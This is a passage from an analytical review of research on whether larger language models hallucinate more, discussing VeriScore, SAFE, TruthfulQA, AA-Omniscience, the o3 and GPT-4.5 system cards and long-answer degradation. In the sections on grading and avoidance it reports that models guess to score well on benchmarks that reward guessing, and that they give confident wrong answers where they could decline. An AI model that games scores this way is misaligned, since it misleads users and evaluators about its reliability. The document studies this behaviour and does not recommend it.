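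The prompts are also atypical, because the team chose ones that had drawn answers with high hallucination scores from earlier models. This favoured prompts that produce undecidable claims. Common topics include travel itineraries, music recommendations and advice on graphics cards, where a helpful answer is likely to contain some praise. Neither Llama 3.1 model was used in the selection, so the choice of prompts does not obviously favour one size. But it probably makes undecidable claims more common than in ordinary use, and it could enlarge any effect of subjective wording.

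### Scoring only verifiable claims

VeriScore, one of the checkers that Abu Ahmad and colleagues used, extracts only verifiable claims and ignores opinions, advice and hypothetical statements. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details a reader needs to identify it. The program then uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against up to ten results.

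Excluding opinions from the count can remove most of a difference between two model sizes. Suppose five of the six undecidable units in answer A are opinions. Without them, A has 17 supported claims out of 20, or 85%, and the gap to answer B shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3.

VeriScore also rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims:

- Precision P = supported claims / extracted claims
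- Recall R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1
- Score = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested. If K is 20, answer A scores 0.85 and answer B scores 0.94. Opinions no longer count as errors, but they still lower an answer's score when they take the place of facts.

Song and colleagues tested 16 models and found that larger models tended to score higher. Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5 out of 100, while two larger Mistral models averaged 56.9 and 58.5. Answer length may explain some of this trend. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and 56.0, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

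Deciding which claims to leave out takes judgement. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a test, which it credits to FactBench, that counts a claim relying on a word like "suitable" or "significant" as unverifiable unless the claim defines the word in measurable terms. "More suitable" can still pass if the context is objective, such as an economic comparison. People do not apply such distinctions consistently. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked annotators whether scientific claims were worth checking, kappa was only 0.29, and it was as low as 0.17 in the arts and humanities. If a checker drops too many of one model's claims, it could either create a difference between model sizes or remove one.

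### Unresolved claims without opinions

Some claims remain unresolved even when opinions are left out. When annotators checked 320 of the claims extracted for VeriScore, they marked 55% as supported, 2.8% as contradicted and about 42% as inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so about 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample were inconclusive rather than contradicted.

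Subjective wording can't explain most of these undecided claims, because the program was meant to filter it out beforehand. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed review of research on nicotine. Others included a connection that no source mentioned. One was that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker might confirm both the victory and the reputation without finding evidence that one led to the other.

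Song and colleagues looked further into 15 inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to verify. They confirmed one by opening the full web page and found weak evidence against another after more searching. The remaining 11 stayed unresolved. If larger models write more sentences that link facts together, they could produce more undecidable claims even without using subjective adjectives, but neither study tested this.

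Obscure subjects have a similar effect. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) examined 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. The models started with central subjects and branched out to more remote ones. The share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% for the nearest subjects to 56% for the most remote. The share shown to be false stayed below 2%, so at least 42% of the claims about the most remote subjects were unverifiable.

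*LLMPEDIA* attributes this to outside sources that lack true information the model can produce. That is plausible, but the low share of false claims is weak evidence for it. A checker needs sources to refute a claim as well as to confirm one, so invented claims are also labelled unverifiable when sources are missing. A larger model could therefore receive more of these labels just by mentioning more obscure subjects.

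### Later tests of wording and size

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared pairs of models and found no consistent effect of size on how certain the wording was. The difference was also not significant when they compared all the models above 8 billion parameters with the rest (p = 0.059). Larger models could still use more evaluative words, such as "solid", without sounding more certain. For example, "this may be a solid introduction" is cautious, but it gives an opinion that VERIFY might still label undecidable, whereas the more confident "This book covers Debian's basics" gives no opinion.

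*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the group behind FactBench, tested larger models on less open-ended requests. It removed prompts with many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, which left 649 of the FactBench prompts. It then added 447 questions from Reddit forums whose moderators require evidence-based answers. Across the twelve models tested, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, larger models within a family generally had better precision and covered more of the relevant facts.

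This fits the idea that the earlier result depended on requests that invite opinions. However, the team also changed the checker. They had found that 12.7% of a sample of facts extracted by SAFE were incomplete, often because a condition was missing. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. The new checker restores such conditions, which could help any model that qualifies its statements carefully.

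The measure of coverage may also favour the largest Llama model. For the FactBench prompts, the list of relevant facts came from the answers of four models, including the 405-billion-parameter model. Its precision is unaffected, because the checker compares each claim with web pages rather than with that list.

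## Larger models that answer more and decline less

The experiments so far mostly scored what models wrote, but a model can also decline to answer a factual question. If larger models decline less often, they can give more false answers even though they know more.

In this invented example, two models receive the same 1,000 questions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 500 |
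| Wrong | 200 | 350 |
| Declined | 500 | 150 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 40% | 41% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 70% |

The larger model answers 200 more questions correctly, but it also gives 150 more wrong answers. Whether it hallucinates more depends on what we divide by. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, the three rates are:

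- **Share of all questions**, i / (c + i + a): how often a person who asks something gets a false answer.
- **Share of answers**, i / (c + i): how often an answer is false once the model has given one.
- **Share of failures**, i / (i + a): how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a correct one.

The share of failures that are wrong answers can rise even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. If the larger model had given 200 wrong answers, like the smaller one, and declined the other 300 questions it failed to answer correctly, this rate would still have risen from 29% to 40%, because the larger model has fewer failures in total.

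### Common misconceptions in TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, an early and widely known study, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. People judged the answers of several models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and a model based on T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans.

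Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. If many web pages repeat a misconception, a model that is better at predicting web text is also more likely to repeat it. They therefore expected that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger.

The scoring also matters because any answer that states nothing false counts as truthful, even "I have no comment." A small model can therefore score well by being vague or irrelevant, while a larger one that gives a clear answer risks being wrong.

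Results for a later model fit this explanation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after pre-training alone, but that training on human feedback then improved its score considerably. TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that large models in general are less truthful, especially about obscure facts, which seldom have a popular wrong answer for a model to copy.

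### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) counted non-answers separately in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. Some were "raw", meaning they had only been pre-trained. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions and, in some cases, to give answers that people prefer.

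The models worked on five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order

Zhou and colleagues phrased each task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but also many more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell sharply. Avoidance almost disappeared in the GPT family with GPT-4. The change was smaller but still clear in the LLaMA family.

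As questions got harder, the models made more errors but mostly did not decline more often, which a careful model would do. Avoidance rarely rose as fast as errors did. The models also failed on some questions that people consider easy, so users could not trust the answers even if they asked only easy questions.

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices it, so Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could tell were difficult. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is straightforward. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own field.

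#### Size or tuning?

The effect of size is hard to isolate because GPT-4 also differs from the smallest GPT-3 model in its training data and tuning. Tuning clearly has an effect of its own. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models come in both raw and tuned versions, with the same size and pre-training. The tuned versions avoided questions much less often and gave many more wrong answers.

To isolate the effect of scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted the raw and tuned models separately against the computing power used to train them. The share of incorrect answers rose considerably with scale among the raw models. It did not fall among the tuned models, even though they gave more correct answers. Incorrect answers also made up a growing share of failures.

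Computing power depends on both the amount of training text and the number of parameters. But the four raw GPT-3 models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the six raw BLOOM models on 350 to 366 billion, so the differences in computing power within these two families come almost entirely from size. The result for raw models is therefore fairly good evidence that size has an effect apart from tuning.

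The small raw models' avoidance may not have reflected caution, since much of it was text that didn't answer the question. A raw model given a sum might continue with another exercise, which counts as avoidant just like "I don't know". Some of the rise in wrong answers may therefore have occurred because larger raw models were better at detecting that the prompt called for an answer. The change from irrelevant text to wrong answers still matters to users, because a plausible wrong number is harder to spot.

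The tasks also limit what the study shows about generated knowledge. Addition depends on calculation, anagrams depend on handling letters, and a model can guess a multiple-choice answer. The question about cities comes closest to testing recall of facts. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal, so the collection can't show how often the problems occur.

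### More claims from o3

OpenAI (2025) reports a similar pattern in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety document released with the models. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people, o3 answered more questions correctly than the older o1, but its hallucination rate was about twice as high.

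OpenAI describes the hallucination rate only as a check of how often the model hallucinated. It is probably a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate were 49% and 51%, which add up to 100%. On that reading, we can work out the other rates for PersonQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, share of answers | Wrong, share of failures |
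|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI explains that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The figures are consistent with this, but o3's answers were also less reliable on average. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more correct and 17 more wrong. Correct answers made up only about 41% of this net increase, compared with 75% of o1's answers. This would happen if o1 mostly declined the questions that both models found hardest. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand the cause.

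The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. Comparing o3 with o4-mini is more useful, since o4-mini is smaller. It gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than o3, although it declined more often. OpenAI says this is expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result justified so many headlines. The difference between o1 and o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA, where the share of wrong answers rose from 44% to 51% and accuracy rose from 47% to 49%.

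#### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 shows that a model can answer more questions without giving more wrong answers. OpenAI made it by scaling up unsupervised learning (here, pre-training), and it is not a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, this kind of scaling makes a model's knowledge more accurate and reduces hallucination.

*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article, reports that GPT-4.5 had 78% accuracy and a 19% hallucination rate on PersonQA, compared with 55% and 20% for o1. GPT-4.5 therefore gave about as many wrong answers as o1 and far more correct ones. The o1 figures differ from those in the o3 system card, which are for a later version of o1.

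GPT-4.5 declined only about 3% of the questions, compared with 25% for o1, so wrong answers made up 86% of GPT-4.5's failures and 44% of o1's. The two models gave about the same number of false answers to the same questions, but GPT-4.5 looks about twice as bad when judged only by the share of its failures that were wrong answers.

The results on SimpleQA were similar. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports an accuracy of 62.5% and a hallucination rate of 37.1%, so GPT-4.5 answered almost every question. It still gave fewer wrong answers than o1, which had a hallucination rate of 44% and declined about 9% of the time. These tests do not isolate the effect of size either, because OpenAI also changed the training methods.

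### Accuracy rises with size, but hallucination rate does not reliably fall

AA-Omniscience allows a more direct test because it includes many models with published parameter counts. Its questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Each model receives instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

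Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly tended to rise with size among the open models. Larger models did not consistently have a lower hallucination rate, which in this benchmark is close to the share of failures. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better overall score than some larger models.

A larger model therefore does not necessarily guess more. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had one of the lower hallucination rates. Models with the same level of knowledge can also differ in how often they guess. xAI's Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy of 39%, but its hallucination rate was 64%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, while GPT-5 answered about 49% wrongly.

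The overall score, called the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here p is the number of partially correct answers. A model that declines every question scores 0. Of the 36 models tested, only three scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In the invented example, the smaller model would score 10 and the larger one 15, even though the smaller model has a much lower hallucination rate.

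These results date from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and hallucination rate still applies.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers build models that guess because of the way most tests award points. The paper, which came partly from OpenAI, argues that when wrong answers aren't penalized, a model, like a student taking an exam, scores better by guessing than by leaving a blank.

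If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and declining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives even a little credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage.

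The remedy is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty of L points per wrong answer, a guess earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, we set that fraction equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9 points. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards a guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

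The choice of threshold can change which model in the invented example comes out ahead:

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 75% | 3 | −300 | −550 |

The larger model gives 350 more answers than the smaller one, 200 more correct and 150 more wrong, so about 57% of the net increase is correct. The two models therefore tie at a threshold of about 57%. Someone who needs more certainty than that is better off with the smaller model, unless the larger one can be trained to decline the answers it is least likely to get right.

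#### What happens when the instructions state the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and decline when errors are costly. They compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the ordinary questions and then with an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

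| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini looks slightly more knowledgeable, but GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead when both models guess. One instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers, with no change in its parameters. A similar difference between a small and a large model could easily come from how willing each is to answer.

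A second experiment tested whether grading discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. A model wrote two answers to each SimpleQA question, compared them and declined to answer if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the change looks harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score also rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

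When the questions included the penalty, the models declined more often as it rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty helps, but a model must also estimate accurately how likely it is to answer correctly.

#### Objections to the argument

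Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use. Dividing responses into correct, wrong and declined also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1945".

The experiments show that common scores favour guessing, but not how much those scores influenced the training of any particular model. Developers may also discourage refusals because users find them annoying. Zhou and colleagues note that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain, which would encourage guessing even without leaderboards.

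The incentive also applies to models of every size, so it does not by itself explain why larger ones would decline less. Partial knowledge may explain the difference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of an earlier version of the argument, rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how confident it should be. If larger models have partial knowledge of more subjects, they face more of these borderline cases, where right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

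This argument is about what happens after pre-training. Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on errors from pre-training itself, and that bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

### Recognising a subject and recalling its details

Larger models might decline to answer less often because they recognise more subjects. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and detailed knowledge separately in *KGHaluBench*. They picked random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each model for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, the details were his occupation, place of birth and children.

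A program set aside responses that declined to answer, then compared each remaining response with a description of the subject. If the two were too dissimilar, it counted an entity-level hallucination. Otherwise, it checked the three details in the response against Wikidata.

The average rate of entity-level hallucinations fell from 54.75% of attempted answers in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in the larger proprietary models. The rate of incorrect details fell less, from roughly 52% to 27%. Larger models usually described the right subject, but about 40% of the stronger models' responses contained one incorrect detail.

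"Incorrect" includes details that the response left out, so this rate overstates false claims. The developers of the proprietary models have not published their sizes, and the averages mix model families, so pairs from the same developer give a better comparison. The table also converts entity-level hallucinations into a share of all questions, by multiplying the published rate by the share of questions each model attempted:

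| Model | Declined | Entity-level, share of answers | Entity-level, share of all questions | Incorrect or missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 6.8% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 21.8% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 38.9% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 23.9% |

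The larger Llama model declined slightly more often than the smaller one and hallucinated far less. The larger gpt-oss model declined less often than the smaller one but still had fewer entity-level hallucinations, even as a share of all questions. In both pairs, the larger model's better knowledge outweighed any extra willingness to answer.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resemble the invented example. GPT-5 declined far fewer questions than GPT-5-mini and was about as reliable when it answered, so it hallucinated on nearly twice the share of all questions. This result calls for caution because the program that checks whether a response describes the right subject matched human judgements only 79% of the time. If the program wrongly rejects a fixed share of good answers, a model that answers more will appear to hallucinate more.

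Models of similar size also differed in how often they declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of cases. Gemma rarely declined, so 58.7% of its responses were entity-level hallucinations, compared with 30.0% for Llama.

### Impossible requests and invented names

A model can recognize some impossible requests from general principles, but to recognize others it would need to know that a plausible name refers to nothing. *Refusing the Impossible* gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that included both kinds. One request was for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory, which is mathematically impossible. Another was for code using "dotenv-vault-lite", a software package that does not exist.

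The table shows the share of responses with fabricated content:

| Model size | Theoretically impossible requests | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or less | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Fabrication on theoretically impossible requests fell steadily with model size, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.002). The trend for invented names was weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, fabricated content for all 22 requests involving invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

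A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks and papers discuss well-known impossibility results, so a larger model can learn them, but no source lists all the packages that do not exist. To reject an invented name, a model has to treat never having encountered it as evidence that the package does not exist, even though it has also learned too little about many real packages. Models did much better when a name looked wrong, fabricating content for 14% of misspelled names of real packages, compared with 94% of invented JavaScript packages.

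In 66% of these fabrications, the model presented the code with full confidence and no warning. In another 19%, it wrote the code after warning that something might be wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* used an AI model to label the responses. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample, though agreement on the type of behaviour was only 67%.

Larger models declined more often on average in this test, with refusals across all the impossible requests rising from about 12% in the smallest size group to 44% in the largest. But the small models all date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, so newer training methods may explain much of the rise. The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe. The smaller one refused in 39% of cases and the larger in 36%, and both fabricated content in 46%.

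## Accuracy over the course of a long answer

Most tests of abstention use short answers, which are either right or wrong. A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so researchers can also count its true claims and check whether its accuracy changes from beginning to end. Two studies of long answers seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in *Long-form factuality in large language models* that larger models are generally more factual, but in July 2026, Chakrabarti concluded in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that they are less reliable. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

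### LongFact and the F1@K score

Wei and colleagues built LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long factual answers. Bang and colleagues give "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?" as an example prompt. Wei and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM-2 families. Developers have since replaced all 13 models.

They checked the answers with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which combines a language model with Google Search:

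1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone.
3. It removes facts that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It searches Google, by default five times per fact.
5. It labels each fact as supported or not supported by the results.

The resulting score, F1@K, combines precision and recall with the formula that VeriScore later adopted. K is the number of supported facts that counts as a complete answer, and Wei and colleagues reported scores for K = 64 and K = 178. The choice of K matters a great deal, as two invented answers show:

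| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 45 | 80 |
| Unsupported facts | 5 | 20 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| F1@64 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| F1@178 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

Answer B contains four times as many unsupported facts but scores higher at both values of K.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, showed a similar pattern. According to Bang and colleagues, it had the highest precision of all the models (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Since GPT-4 Turbo was no more precise, its lead must have come from writing more supported facts. The LongFact results are therefore good evidence that larger models gave fuller answers, but weaker evidence that their individual claims were more likely to be true.

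*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims separately from precision. Other papers still combine the two, such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker.

#### How SAFE compares with human annotators

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements. It also cost about 20 times less than the annotators. Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of such claims, replied that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

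The annotators were also at a disadvantage because their labels came from an earlier study of biographies that restricted them to particular Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by giving three annotators full internet access to check 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of them on 84.5% of the facts.

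The way SAFE splits answers into facts can distort the score even when it labels each fact correctly. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four facts: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An answer gets credit for the trivial first fact, and a single mistake about the museum could count three times.

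### Why accuracy falls as an answer gets longer

F1@K gives the whole answer one score, so it can't show where the errors are. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, looked at their order in biographies written by Llama 2 models. For each biography, they found the point that best separates supported facts from unsupported ones:

Drift score = the highest value, over all split points, of ½ × (share supported before the split + share unsupported after it)

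A score of 1 means that every supported fact comes before every unsupported one. The average score was 0.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.77 for the 13-billion one and 0.78 for the 70-billion one. The share of supported facts rose from 34.8% for the smallest model to 44.6% for the largest, but the tendency to put supported facts first hardly changed.

Because the score uses the best split, even facts in random order can score well above 0.5. So Spataru and colleagues compared the biographies with random reorderings of the same facts, and found statistically significant drift in more than 40% of the largest model's biographies.

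The drift may occur because a model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. When they asked for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. They then asked for either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised the share of supported facts by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although the total length was the same.

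The other main explanation for the decline is that an early error causes later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put mistakes into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let GPT-4o continue. The mistakes lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence's precision only fell from 92.0% to 91.5%. Precision after the first sentence was slightly higher with the mistakes (91.2%) than without them (90.8%). In GPT-4o's biographies, at least, running out of reliable facts explains the decline much better than early errors do.

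### Hallucination snowballing

Early errors matter more when later claims have to justify them. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. When asked about 9677, which is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

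Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that a model makes to fit an earlier mistake, although it can identify the claim as false when it sees it alone. When shown their false explanations separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on questions about senators and most errors on the other questions, though mistakes in the reasoning could still lead to further false claims.

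GPT-4, the stronger model, got only 16.6% of the original questions right, compared with 39.9% for ChatGPT. The correct answer was always "yes" for the prime number questions and always "no" for the other two sets, so a model's score depends heavily on which word it tends to start with. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

The results for biographies and yes-or-no questions don't contradict each other, because a model that wrongly says 9677 is not prime needs false factors to support its claim, while a wrong birth date doesn't require a wrong career. There is also some evidence that errors lead to more errors in long step-by-step tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters did better when its input contained fewer earlier turns, and so fewer of its own past errors.

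### Does accuracy fall faster in larger models?

Chakrabarti argues that snowballing gets worse with model size. The main comparison covers six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Chakrabarti also checks two other families, using two OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion) and three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion).

The largest set of prompts covers 401 topics from LongFact++. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, made this collection by adding many new prompts to LongFact, including requests for biographies, citations and details of court cases. Chakrabarti had Claude, Anthropic's model, split the answers into claims and search the web to label each one as supported or unsupported. A logistic regression then estimated the chance that a claim is unsupported at each relative position, from 0 at the start of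 the answer to 1 at the end. If e₀ is the error rate at the start and e₁ the error rate at the end, then:

Degradation = (e₁ − e₀) / e₀

These are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the two before them. For example, the largest model's error rate at the end is 11.1% × (1 + 1.528), or about 28%.

| Parameters | Supported claims overall | Error at start | Degradation | Error at end (approx.) | Rise in points (approx.) |
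|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

Error rates fell with every increase in model size, both at the start and at the end of an answer, and the largest model made fewer errors at the end than the smallest made at the start. The statement that bigger models are less reliable rests on the relative rise in errors between start and end, which was eleven times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, and not on the error rates themselves. The absolute rise was greatest at 4 billion parameters, not at 32 billion.

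A relative rise in error rate depends heavily on the starting rate. The smallest model began with an error rate of 63%, so even if every claim at the end had been false, its relative rise would have been only 59%, compared with 152.8% for the largest model.

The largest model was also slightly more stable than the smallest if we measure the relative loss of accuracy instead of the growth in errors. The supported share fell from about 37% to 28% in the smallest model, a relative loss of 24%, and from about 89% to 72% in the largest, a relative loss of 19%.

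Comparing odds avoids the problem of a ceiling and gives Chakrabarti some support. The odds of an error grew from the start of an answer to the end by a factor of about 1.5 in the smallest model, 2.7 at 4 billion parameters, 2.2 at 14 billion and 3.1 at 32 billion. Accuracy therefore seems to fall more steeply in larger models, but most of that steepening comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

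#### Results on other prompts

On two smaller sets of prompts, the largest Qwen3 model looks worse. Its error rate rose from 14% to about 45% in biographies of 64 people, and from 45% to about 85% on WildHallucinations, here a sample of 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations. Both rises were the largest in absolute terms among the six Qwen3 models. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at about 36% and 70%, so the largest model was less accurate by the end of an answer on both sets. The margins are wide, though, with the largest model's degradation on biographies at 229.6%, plus or minus 79 points. Its biographies also contained only about eight facts each.

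The paper reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold, which seems to come from comparing that 229.6% with 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model was already wrong in 90% of its first claims, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11%.

Results for the other model families are also mixed. On LongFact++, the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points in the smaller OLMo 3 model and 19 in the larger, but the larger model still ended with a lower error rate (about 32% against 45%). In the biographies, the larger OLMo 3 model degraded less, although that estimate is not statistically significant.

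### Errors that follow errors

Chakrabarti also counted how often one unsupported claim directly follows another. For the main figures, Chakrabarti used only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, to exclude topics on which a model had either complete knowledge or none.

| Qwen3 parameters | Error after a supported claim | Error after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
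|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
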